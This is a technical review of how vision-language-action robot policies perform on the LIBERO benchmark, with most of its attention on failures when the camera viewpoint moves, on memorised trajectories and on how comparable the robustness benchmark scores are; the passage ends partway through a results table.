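# Vision-language-action robot models: failures under camera viewpoint changes and trajectory memorisation in benchmarks

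## How vision-language-action robot models work and how LIBERO tests them

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs motions for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. A VLA is one kind of policy, the robotics term for any rule that maps what a robot observes to its next actions. A related model, the world-action model (WAM), predicts actions together with future images or states, and researchers test it on the same tasks.

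Many vision-language-action policies succeed in more than 95% of their attempts on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. But they can fail when someone moves the camera, and some repeat a motion from training after the scene has changed. Whether the two failures have a common cause depends on how a policy uses its images from one moment to the next.

### One control cycle

A VLA controls a robot by repeatedly converting camera images and an instruction into actions. In *NF-VLA* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives two camera images, resizes each to 384 by 384 pixels and condenses each into 36 tokens, the vectors that the network processes. The instruction takes up another 50 tokens, and one more encodes proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper position. From these 123 tokens the network produces an action chunk, a sequence of ten steps predicted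 at once. Each step has seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

The robot executes some or all of the chunk, takes new images, and the cycle repeats. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the action horizon H as the number of actions that one model call returns, and the query interval Q as the number that the robot executes before it takes new images. Q cannot exceed H.

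Between camera images, the robot acts on old information. The original OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, predicted one action at a time and took about a quarter of a second to compute each one. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) changed it to predict eight actions in one pass and had the simulated arm execute all eight before the model received new images. On a physical two-armed robot that takes 25 commands a second, they used chunks of 25 actions, so the arms moved for a full second using one set of images. Although the robot acted on older images, predicting chunks of actions in parallel raised average success in simulation from 76.5% to 90.2%, perhaps because small errors have fewer chances to accumulate when the model makes predictions less often.

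### Demonstrations and cameras

A VLA learns its motions from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task being done successfully. In fine-tuning, developers continue training a broadly trained network on a small set of demonstrations for the robot and tasks at hand. OpenVLA was first trained on about a million robot episodes, and Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned it on roughly 500 demonstrations at a time. For each recorded moment, the network receives the observation and predicts a chunk, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the gap between that chunk and what the demonstrator did. Kim and colleagues measured the gap as the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated numbers. Other groups use more elaborate objectives that also train the network to imitate the demonstrator.

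This objective doesn't account for the reason behind a motion, so any cue in the input that predicts the demonstrated action will lower the error, whether it is the position of the bowl or the general look of the scene. Kim and colleagues observed this problem on their two-armed robot. Without an extra component that feeds the instruction into the image processing, the policy approached the named object only 33% of the time, which is chance with three objects.

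The images usually come from a third-person camera, which stays fixed in the scene and shows the arm and the table together, and a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper. In LIBERO's demonstrations the third-person camera never moves, so a given spot on the table always falls on the same pixels, and a network can learn where things are without learning anything general about cameras. The camera position and orientation used in the demonstrations are called the nominal camera, and any departure from them is a viewpoint shift. The wrist image shows how far an object is from the gripper and doesn't change when the third-person camera is moved.

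Under normal conditions the second camera matters little. The policy of Kim and colleagues reached 95.3% on LIBERO with the third-person image alone and 97.1% with the wrist image and proprioception added. (They added both inputs together, so the 1.8 points do not belong to the wrist camera alone.)

### The LIBERO protocol

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark for a different purpose. They wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. VLA researchers kept the tasks and dropped the sequence. Of the 130 tasks, all for a simulated Franka Panda arm, they usually report on 40, in four suites of ten:

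- **LIBERO-Spatial** varies the layout. The arm must put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls, and only their location tells them apart.
- **LIBERO-Object** varies the thing to pick up. The instructions run "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", then the same for milk, butter and so on.
- **LIBERO-Goal** keeps the objects and their arrangement and varies the goal. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instructions, among them "turn on the stove" and "put the wine bottle on the rack". Since the scene is the same for all ten tasks, only the instruction can separate them.
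- **LIBERO-Long** chains several steps, such as placing two mugs on two different plates.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Some groups discard demonstrations that fail on playback, so the training set can be smaller than the nominal 2,000. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) used 1,693.

The policy attempts each task 50 times, which gives 500 attempts, or rollouts, per suite and 2,000 in all. Liu and colleagues ran only 20 per task, but 50 is now the convention. The simulator supplies a fixed list of starting states, and Deng and colleagues used each once. A rollout succeeds if the arm completes the task within a step limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. The simulator checks for completion automatically by testing a logical condition, such as whether the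 top drawer is open and the bowl is in it.

Liu and colleagues print the complete scene file for that drawer task, and it allows little variation. The bowl starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, which is 5 cm if the unit is the metre. The plate starts in another square of the same size, and the cabinet can shift by a centimetre. The file fixes the orientation of all three and has no entry for the camera.

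In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same point formally. They describe a task by its instruction, its visual surroundings, its objects, the objects' starting positions and its success condition. Only the starting positions change between training and testing, and only slightly. Most machine-learning test sets contain cases that were not in the training data, but LIBERO reuses the training tasks with these small changes, which critics argue rewards memorisation.

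### How close the scores are to the ceiling

Scores on this test have risen quickly. Success rates compared in *Beyond Which* (2026) range from 75.1% for Octo and 76.5% for OpenVLA, both from 2024, to 98.9% for the paper's own model. Other 2026 policies score nearly as high. Deng and colleagues report 1,967 successes in 2,000 rollouts, *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974, including every rollout of LIBERO-Object, and *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) reports 1,976.

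The highest and lowest of these three scores differ by nine rollouts out of 2,000, or 0.45 percentage points. At a true success rate of 98%, the standard error over 2,000 rollouts is about 0.3 points, so a gap this small is almost no evidence of which policy is better.

Developers reported those figures for their own models. In a more independent check, *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released policies (four VLAs and two WAMs) for 6,000 rollouts each. The policies averaged between 96.52% and 98.10%. Several policies with neighbouring scores differed by less than one policy's scores varied from run to run, and Wang and colleagues decline to rank them. They also class only three of the six runs as fully faithful to the official set-up, though the scores of those three are just as close together. Policies have the most room for improvement on LIBERO-Long, where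 they scored from 91.4% to 96.6%.

The same policy can score differently on LIBERO from one evaluation to another. π0.5, a VLA that appears in most comparisons, reached 96.52% in the runs of Wang and colleagues and 97.7% in those of Grachev and colleagues, a gap almost as wide as the spread across all six policies. The gap was larger for its predecessor, π0, which scores 94.2% in published tables but managed only 71.9% when Grachev and colleagues ran the public version. LIBERO is therefore close to saturated for the best policies in a careful set-up, but not for every model available to download.

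### What a moved camera does to a reach

Suppose a gripper starts 20 cm from a bowl, with a third-person camera filming the scene. Someone then swings the camera 15 degrees around a vertical line through the gripper's starting point and moves nothing else. In the new image, the bowl appears where a bowl 15 degrees further around the gripper would have appeared before. A policy that still uses the old mapping from camera to robot therefore moves the gripper the right distance, but in a direction that is off by 15 degrees.

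The bowl and the point where the gripper ends up both lie on a circle of radius d = 20 cm, an angle θ = 15° apart. The distance between them is

2d · sin(θ/2) = 2 × 20 cm × sin 7.5° ≈ 5.2 cm.

A swing of 5 degrees would cause a miss of 1.7 cm, and one of 30 degrees a miss of 10.4 cm. In the drawer task, the bowl never starts more than about 3.5 cm from the centre of its square, so a 15-degree swing produces a larger error than any bowl displacement the policy had to handle there.

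Taking new images does not necessarily correct this error. If the policy works out the bowl's position on the table from the third-person image and the gripper's position from proprioception, every new image gives the same wrong position for the bowl, and the gripper settles about 5 cm away from it however often the cycle repeats. If the policy instead steers by the gap between gripper and bowl in the image, the same camera shift still puts its heading off by 15 degrees at each look. But the gap keeps shrinking, and with short steps the gripper reaches the bowl along a slightly curved path of 20.7 cm. A trained network may not follow either strategy exactly, and a wrist camera may correct the last few centimetres if the bowl comes into its view.

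Measured losses vary widely, as this would suggest. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the third-person camera and found drops of 19 to 91 points across ten policies. Some failures are also much larger than a 5 cm miss. Zhang and colleagues describe rollouts of a VLA called X-VLA in which, after a camera change at the start, the gripper never came within 18 cm of its target.

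### Three ways of using images

A policy can succeed on LIBERO while it uses its images in quite different ways, and a camera move affects each of them differently.

In **blind replay**, the robot runs through a stored motion and the images have no effect, much as in open-loop replay, where it executes a recorded action sequence without any new observation. In **scene-triggered replay**, the robot uses the images to select a stored motion but does not adjust that motion to the actual positions of objects. In **visual correction**, the robot keeps using the images to adjust its motion as it moves, so the gripper follows an object to a new place or tries again after a missed grasp.

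| | Object moved | Camera moved, objects unmoved | Images blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind replay | Gripper goes to the old place | No change | No change |
| Scene-triggered replay | Gripper goes to a place from training | Works if the new view still selects the right motion | Selection breaks down |
| Visual correction | Gripper follows the object | Depends on the learned link between image and robot | Steering breaks down |

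The policies that researchers have checked seem unlikely to be replaying trajectories without using the images. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the third-person view, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, so the wrist image alone is often enough. The all-black result shows that the policies need images, but not whether they use them to select a memorised trajectory or to steer the robot as it moves, since both would fail without images.

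Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene but kept the instruction to pick it up. The gripper still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed on air, so the familiar scene was apparently enough to trigger a replay of the motion. Grachev and colleagues deliberately built a policy that selects from stored demonstrations. It compares the current images with the demonstration frames, finds the nearest ones and executes a weighted average of the actions that followed them.

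That lookup policy also shows that selecting a stored motion and correcting a movement are not sharply distinct. It searches again after each chunk, so a changed image can lead to a different stored motion. If 50 demonstrations place a single bowl at random in a 5 cm square, a new starting position is on average less than half a centimetre from one in the demonstrations. Picking the nearest stored motion would then look much like steering. The difference shows when an object is somewhere that no demonstration covers.

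Recovering from a mistake is the clearest sign that a policy uses vision to correct its actions. On Kim and colleagues' two-armed robot, π0 missed a green pepper and reached for it again. Another VLA, RDT-1B, failed to place a bowl properly, then poured the ingredients where the bowl should have been. Kim and colleagues suspect that RDT-1B relied too heavily on proprioception and too little on its cameras. These are single rollouts chosen to show a contrast, so they do not establish how often either policy behaves that way.

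The middle column of the table implies that a camera failure does not prove memorisation. A policy that replayed its motions without using its images would do just as well after the camera moved, provided that the objects were where they had been in the demonstrations. A policy whose performance collapses when the camera moves must therefore be using its images, but the collapse alone does not show whether it uses them to select a memorised motion or to steer the motion as it happens.

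## Simulation tests with the camera moved before the task starts

The most direct test of camera dependence is to move the third-person camera before a rollout and keep it there while the policy attempts the task. Most of the evidence on viewpoint shifts comes from such tests, most of which use LIBERO-Plus.

Earlier benchmarks made similar changes in other simulators. COLOSSEUM (2024) varied the camera, lighting, background and object layout, and VLATest (2025) varied the camera, lighting, layout and instruction. Fei and colleagues credit both with generating test scenes automatically when other benchmarks often relied on fewer than 100 hand-made ones, but object that neither measured differences within a category closely. If a policy failed with a moved camera, its score didn't show whether it had failed at 5 degrees or only at 50. LIBERO-Plus was meant to fix this but only partly does.

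### What LIBERO-Plus changes

Fei and colleagues take the usual 40 LIBERO tasks and change one thing at a time, in seven categories. For layout, they add unfamiliar objects or shift the target object. For background, they swap the textures of the walls and table. Lighting covers the colour, direction, highlights and shadows of the light, and noise covers blur and fog in the images. They also start the arm with different joint angles, and they have a language model reword the instruction. The seventh category moves the third-person camera in one of three ways:

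- They slide it back along its line of sight, to between 1.01 and 2 times its nominal distance from the centre of the scene.
- They move it over a sphere around the scene, horizontally and vertically, within cones of 15 to 75 degrees.
- They leave it where it is and turn it by 2 to 10 degrees.

The wrist camera stays as it was in training.

They generated 500 variants for each category in each suite, 14,000 in total. They then removed the variants that all or most of their baseline models had solved, balanced the subcategories and kept 10,030, of which 1,599 move the camera. A policy attempts each variant once. Unless noted otherwise, all scores in this section are zero-shot, meaning that the policy trained only on the standard demonstrations.

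### Camera losses beside the other losses

The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further by trial and error. Every column except the one for the filtered set includes the easy variants that were later removed.

| Policy | Nominal | Camera moved | Camera moved, filtered set | New starting pose | Lighting | Background |
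|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
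| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

Averaged over the ten policies, moving the camera lowers the score by 62 points and changing the starting pose lowers it by 60. Image noise lowers it by 40, changes in lighting and layout by 30 each, rewording the instruction by 25 and a new background by 23. A policy's nominal score is a poor guide to its score with the camera moved. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are two points apart under nominal conditions but 55 points apart with the camera moved, and π0-FAST has one of the lower nominal scores but the highest of the ten after the move.

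The pattern makes sense if the policies have learned to link positions in the image to arm motions. New textures and lighting change pixel colours but leave the bowl in the same place in the image. Moving the camera shifts the bowl's place in the image, and a new starting pose requires a motion that the arm never made from that pose in training.

Lighting changes have only a small effect on some policies, but OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lose 50 to 72 points.

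The ranking by average also depends on the ranges that Fei and colleagues chose, because no common scale relates a degree of camera rotation to a change of wallpaper. The size of the change in starting pose is itself unclear. They give it as 0.1 to 0.5, apparently in radians, but the labels on their example images put the overall change in joint angles (the square root of the summed squares) at 3.2 to 3.6. If all seven joints of the arm moved by 0.5, the overall change would be only 1.3. The near tie between camera and starting pose may therefore not mean much.

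### What the wrist camera contributes

The clearest comparison in the table is between OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera. The wrist camera adds 1.8 points under nominal conditions and 43 points when the third-person camera is moved.

A wrist camera gives the policy a second view, which still matches its training and can guide the end of the reach when the other camera has been moved.

This comparison may not be perfectly controlled. Fei and colleagues trained the version without a wrist camera themselves, and describe the missing camera as the difference. But its nominal score of 95.3% matches the one Kim and colleagues reported for a version that also lacked proprioception. If the two are the same design, some of the 43 points could be due to proprioception.

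Most of the other policies fit this pattern. With a moved camera, the three that rely on the third-person view alone scored 4% or less, while the two close relatives of OpenVLA-OFT that kept the wrist image scored about 58%. π0 is the exception because it fell to 15.8% despite taking several images. A later rerun of π0, discussed below, gave a very different result.

A wrist camera can also hurt performance. When the arm starts in a new pose, its camera does too, which makes both views unfamiliar. That may be why OpenVLA-OFT did slightly worse than its one-camera version in this category (37.2% against 43.7%).

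The benefit also varies with the task and the training. On the filtered set, OpenVLA-OFT solved 88.3% of the camera variants in LIBERO-Spatial but only 38.9% in LIBERO-Object. The version trained on all suites together did better in LIBERO-Object (70.2%) than in LIBERO-Spatial (55.3%). The two versions' averages over the four suites are nearly equal (56.4% and 55.6%), so they don't show how joint training affected individual suites.

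The 88.3% on LIBERO-Spatial is surprising because the suite uses two identical bowls that differ only in position. The policy may not be working out positions from the new view, however, since it could score just as well by recognising the scene, replaying a memorised trajectory and using a wrist camera to correct the grasp.

### Two disturbances at once

A robot in a new room is likely to face a new camera position, new lighting and new walls all at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts for each pair. They left out reworded instructions because other tests had suggested that the instruction has little effect on the policy's actions.

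To say that a pair does extra harm, one needs an expectation for the pair. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with nothing changed, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates under each perturbation alone, and s₁₁ for the rate under both. Fei and colleagues take the successful rollouts and compute the covariance between the presence of one perturbation and the presence of the other. With a little algebra, this is negative exactly when

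s₁₁ < s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀.

The two effects should therefore multiply. Moving the camera leaves 59% of normal success and changing the background leaves 88%, so doing both should leave 59% of 88%, or 52%. The next table compares this expectation with the results, taking the unperturbed success rate as 97.1%. The last column shows the rate expected if the two losses add instead. In this experiment, moving the camera alone left a success rate of 57.3%.

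| Second perturbation | Alone | With camera moved | Expected if effects multiply | Expected if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 85.8 | 37.7 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Lighting | 82.1 | 39.7 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Layout | 71.8 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| Noise | 71.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
| Starting pose | 39.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 0 |

All five camera pairs did worse than the multiplicative expectation, and Fei and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". That seems too strong for results from a single policy, and the finding depends on how the expected loss is calculated. If losses should add, then combining the camera change with layout, noise or starting pose did less harm than expected, and only the combinations with background and lighting did more. Only those two camera pairs would remain significant after a standard correction for testing 15 pairs.

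By either measure, a new background hurts OpenVLA-OFT more when the camera has also moved. It lowers the score by 11 points with the camera in its usual place and by 20 with the camera moved. Perhaps a familiar background helps the policy orient itself in an unfamiliar view. Someone who tested this policy with only the camera moved would measure 57%, and could then see 38% in a room with different walls.

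### How modest the shifts are

Fei and colleagues write that success falls from 95% to below 30% "under modest perturbations". This description fits some of the camera shifts but clearly not others.

A turn of 2 to 10 degrees is about what a knock to the camera's stand might cause. If the camera is one metre from the centre of the table, for example, a 2-degree turn moves the point it aims at by 3.5 cm, and a 10-degree turn moves it by 18 cm.

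The moves over the sphere go much further. Fei and colleagues label their example images with horizontal rotations of 8, 40, 47, 61 and 74 degrees, four of them combined with a vertical rotation of 15 degrees. At 74 degrees, a camera one metre from the centre has moved 2 × 1 m × sin 37° ≈ 1.2 m and views the table almost from the side. For a 20 cm reach, the calculation in the previous section gives a miss of 16 cm at 47 degrees and 24 cm, more than the reach itself, at 74 degrees. Sliding the camera back to twice its distance halves the width and height of every object in the image, which leaves the bowl with a quarter of its pixels.

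The success tables pool all three kinds of camera change into one number, so they don't show whether the failures come from the large shifts or the small ones. This matters because anyone who installed a camera 74 degrees from its old position would expect to have to recalibrate something.

The overall scores still allow a rough estimate of how the weakest policies handle small camera shifts. Fei and colleagues balanced the subcategories, so suppose that about a third of the 1,599 camera variants only turn the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. UniVLA solved 1.8% of all camera variants. Even if all those successes were on small turns, it would have solved only about 5% of the small turns. This estimate is a little harsh because the filtering had already removed some easy variants, but UniVLA, OpenVLA and WorldVLA clearly can't cope with even modest shifts. The same reasoning can't show how well OpenVLA-OFT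 handles small shifts, because with a score of 56.4% it might solve all of them and fail most of the large ones.

A model can handle the large shifts. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT with varied cameras, and the retrained version solved 92.8% of the camera variants, so the images usually contain enough information to do the task.

### Grading difficulty by what other models can solve

Fei and colleagues sorted the LIBERO-Plus variants into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved them, not by the size of the shift. All four models solved the level 1 variants, and none solved the level 5 variants.

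A graph of success against level is circular for the reference models, because by definition they succeed on all of level 1 and none of level 5. For other policies, a falling curve shows that they tend to fail where the reference models failed, as expected of RIPT-VLA and the other relatives of OpenVLA-OFT. The curve can't show how much rotation a policy tolerates.

The levels are also lopsided for cameras. Since UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the camera variants, level 1 can contain at most 29 of the 1,599. A variant with a slightly turned camera can be assigned a high level merely because UniVLA and π0 fail on almost all camera variants. Each model also tried each variant only once, so some variants will be a level too high or too low by chance. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) similarly objects that averaging over models can bias the levels and makes them hard to interpret.

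The filtering also depends on the models available at the time. OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7% in one table and 56.4% in another because the second figure was calculated after the filtering removed 401 of the 2,000 camera variants, many of them easy. Under changed lighting, however, OpenVLA-OFT's score rose from 85.8% to 88.7% after filtering, and UniVLA's rose from 59.1% to 69.0%. Removing easy variants can't raise scores, so evening out the subcategories must have changed the mix of variants. Overall, the filtering widened the gap between OpenVLA-OFT's lighting and camera scores from 26 points to 32 with no change in the policy.

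### Policies from 2026

Later work mostly reports results on the filtered set. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces the world-action model ΔWAM and compares it with a range of other policies. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained their own version of the VLA ABot-M0 with a different base vision-language model. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built w²VLA and compared it with OTTER; both are small policies.

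| Policy | Nominal | Camera moved | New starting pose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | *ΔWAM* |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | *ΔWAM* |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | Tsagkas and colleagues, from another paper |
| ABot-M0, retrained | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | Ma and colleagues |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 64.2 | 67.7 | *ΔWAM* |
| π0, rerun | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | *ΔWAM* |
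| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6 | 60.4 | 67.9 | *ΔWAM* |
| OTTER | 77.2 | 49.1 | 47.6 | Tsagkas and colleagues |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | *ΔWAM* |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 16.4 | 44.5 | *ΔWAM* |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | Tsagkas and colleagues |

The near-total collapses of 2025 are no longer typical, but camera changes remain the hardest category. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, the best camera score of any policy is 75.8%. The best score in each of the other six categories is at least 85.7%, and in five of them it is above 91%.

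The two main weaknesses of 2025, new starting poses and moved cameras, also no longer always occur together. ΔWAM solves 96.2% of the variants with a new starting pose and X-VLA solves 89.7%, yet they lose 37 and 75 points respectively when the camera moves. World-action models, such as Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM, appear near both ends of the table, so predicting future images does not by itself protect a model against camera changes.

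w²VLA is the most informative failure, because its designers removed one of the usual suspects. The policy receives a map of where the target object lies in the image. In the LIBERO tests Tsagkas and colleagues took this map directly from the simulator, since the network that normally produces it could not recognise some of LIBERO's crude objects (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). So the policy always had the correct location of the object in the picture. It lost less than 2 points each from lighting, background and noise, and 79 points from a moved camera.

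Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this result to the policy having learned which arm motion goes with which place in the image, a mapping that holds only for the training camera. This is almost exactly the error in the previous section's reach example. The explanation may not apply to other policies, because w²VLA takes object locations on an image grid by design, and OTTER, which has no such map, lost only 28 points. Still, this case shows that better object recognition alone would not solve the problem.

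The weakness also appears outside LIBERO. *ΔWAM* reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven categories to simulated two-armed tasks. Camera changes do the most damage to five of the six policies compared, all except π0.5. ΔWAM falls from 92.2% to 19.1%, Fast-WAM from 91.2% to 30.4% and another world-action model, LingBot-VA, from 92.1% to 28.9%. π0.5 starts lower, at 78.4%, but keeps the most, at 45.6%. Its large and varied robot training data may be the reason, though LingBot-VA also had robot pretraining and kept much less.

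### Grading by the size of the disturbance

Two further benchmarks respond to gaps in LIBERO-Plus. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 22 disturbances, each with three strengths fixed in advance without reference to any model. The disturbances fall into five groups: vision, language, proprioception, action execution and the environment. The vision group has ten, including a shift of the camera's pose. Each policy runs 200 undisturbed rollouts and 13,200 disturbed ones, and every disturbed rollout has the same task and random seed as an undisturbed one.

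The advantage of this design is that it shows how much motion blur each policy tolerates. π0.5 kept 67% of its undisturbed success under mild blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while a policy called TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three levels. LIBERO-Plus has no comparable results for camera angles.

Seven policies that scored 79% to 97% without disturbances fell to between 40% and 63% across all disturbances. On average, they kept 55% of their success under vision disturbances and 54% when proprioception was faulty. Noise in the reported gripper position was one of the most damaging disturbances and left only 39%. One would expect these results from policies that locate the bowl by camera and the gripper by proprioception.

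The benchmark may overstate the harm from every disturbance, including the camera shift. Chen and colleagues stop every rollout after 220 steps, which could cut off long tasks when a disturbance slows the arm down. Even the mildest disturbance on average, an extra object on the table, left only 78% of undisturbed success. Under changes of brightness, π0.5 kept 76.8% of its undisturbed success and solved about 74.5% of rollouts, close to what it would get by solving the three shorter suites and failing nearly all of LIBERO-Long. But this explanation is a guess, because the undisturbed rollouts apparently had the same limit and π0.5 solved 97% of them.

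*LIBERO-X* tests combined changes at five levels, each adding a new difficulty to the ones before: small shifts of objects, larger shifts, rearranged scenes, objects with new colours and textures, and finally reworded instructions. It also provides 2,520 new training demonstrations, which people recorded in 100 scenes. Each scene has several tasks so that a policy can't infer the task from the scene alone. None of the five levels moves the camera, so a policy could do well on LIBERO-X and still depend completely on the nominal view.

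### Why one model has several scores

π0 solved 13.8% of the filtered camera variants according to Fei and colleagues, and 61.0% in the rerun that *ΔWAM* lists. This is the largest disagreement in the literature covered here, and the details are odd. The rerun also raised success from new starting poses, from 6.0% to 40.8%. But lighting moved by only 4 points and noise by 1, and the nominal score was 3 points lower. Something about the two set-ups affected the categories that depend on geometry and hardly touched the rest.

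The most likely explanation is that "π0" refers to more than one set of trained weights. The low nominal score that Grachev and colleagues got from the public version is consistent with this. Differences in fine-tuning or in how the software crops and resizes images could also contribute. The 13.8% figure should therefore not be quoted as a property of π0's design. With the rerun's score of 61.0%, π0 is also no longer an exception in the wrist-camera comparison, because the other two-camera policies of that generation score about the same.

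The two scores for ABot-M0, 60.4% and 65.7%, come from networks with different base models. With 1,599 attempts, the standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the gap of about 5 points is unlikely to be chance. The two scores for π0.5, 75.4% and 72.0%, differ by about twice the standard error of the difference, which could be luck or a small difference in set-up.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. Without perturbations, OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.5% and UniVLA 79.0% in tests by Chen and colleagues, compared with 97.1% and 95.2% in LIBERO-Plus. Chen and colleagues gave all models the same step limit and an action horizon of ten steps, whereas OpenVLA-OFT was designed to execute eight.

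Ma and colleagues found duplicate results for 101 variants in their own output, three of them with conflicting outcomes, but this could shift their total by only a few hundredths of a point. There is a larger discrepancy in *ΔWAM*, which reports a total of 87.8% over all LIBERO-Plus variants, 2.1 points above π0.5. The paper defines the total as successes divided by attempts, but weighting its seven category scores by the published number of variants in each gives 82.8%, which would put it below π0.5. The same calculation reproduces π0.5's total almost exactly.

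Comparing results from a single team's runs avoids most of these problems. The 43-point difference between OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera is therefore better evidence than any ranking that combines scores from several papers.

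## Simulation tests with the camera moved during the task

LIBERO-MAX, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests camera shifts and other changes that happen partway through a task. When a camera moves before the task starts, the policy sees the unfamiliar view from its first look. If someone instead knocks the camera while the arm is reaching, the policy has to continue from a position it reached using the old view, perhaps while still executing actions planned from that view.

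### Two rollouts with the same beginning

LIBERO-MAX consists of 8,000 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair have the same task, instruction, starting state and random seed. In the Base rollout, the policy runs without interruption and the evaluation software records its actions. In the Dynamic rollout, the software restores the starting state and replays the recorded actions exactly until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a designated object. It then makes one lasting change and lets the policy continue.

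The two rollouts in a LIBERO-MAX pair are identical up to the change, so any difference in outcome must come from what followed it. Comparing unrelated rollouts with and without the change could also measure the average loss in performance, but it couldn't show which failures would have happened anyway, because a policy may take a different path on each attempt and fail for reasons unconnected with the change.

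The software makes eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs for each. It moves the target object, moves the object's destination, shifts the camera, changes the lighting, corrupts the images with noise and a blocked patch, recolours the scene, adds five irrelevant objects or puts an obstacle in the way. The camera change combines a new position, a sideways turn and a different field of view.

Zhang and colleagues drew 5,600 cases from Fei and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus variants and 2,400 from Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO variants. The base rollouts therefore already contain an altered scene, arm pose or instruction, which is why π0.5 solves only 79.7% of them.

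### The four outcomes of a pair

Each pair has four possible outcomes, counted here for two VLAs.

| Base | Dynamic | MolmoAct2 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 5,091 | 916 |
| Success | Failure | 1,336 | 1,170 |
| Failure | Success | 264 | 287 |
| Failure | Failure | 1,309 | 5,627 |

The net loss is the number of successes lost minus the number gained, divided by all pairs. For MolmoAct2 this is (1,336 − 264) / 8,000, or 13.4 percentage points. MolmoAct2 loses 1,336 / (5,091 + 1,336), or 20.8%, of its Base successes. SmolVLA loses 56.1% of its Base successes, but its net loss is smaller, at 11.0 points, because it solved few cases in Base.

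The gains in the third row are odd, since a disturbance should rarely make a task easier. Most are probably luck. New images lead to slightly different actions, and a grasp that would have slipped happens to hold. Luck must also turn some successes into failures, so the share lost probably overstates how often a change makes a case too hard for the policy. A control with a trivial change, such as a barely visible shift in colour, would show how large this effect is.

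### Results for 14 policies

The first two numeric columns of the table show success rates in percent, and the changes are in percentage points. The last column covers only the 1,000 pairs in which the camera moved.

| Policy | Type | Base | Dynamic | Change | Base successes lost | Change, camera pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 80.3 | 66.9 | −13.4 | 20.8% | −17.9 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 79.7 | 65.7 | −13.9 | 21.6% | −23.9 |
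| DM0.5 | VLA | 79.8 | 62.1 | −17.7 | 25.5% | −33.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 77.4 | 59.3 | −18.2 | 25.8% | −23.9 |
| HiMem-WAM | WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | −15.3 | 26.6% | +0.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | Hybrid | 73.5 | 54.3 | −19.2 | 30.0% | −31.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 70.3 | 52.0 | −18.3 | 30.3% | −30.6 |
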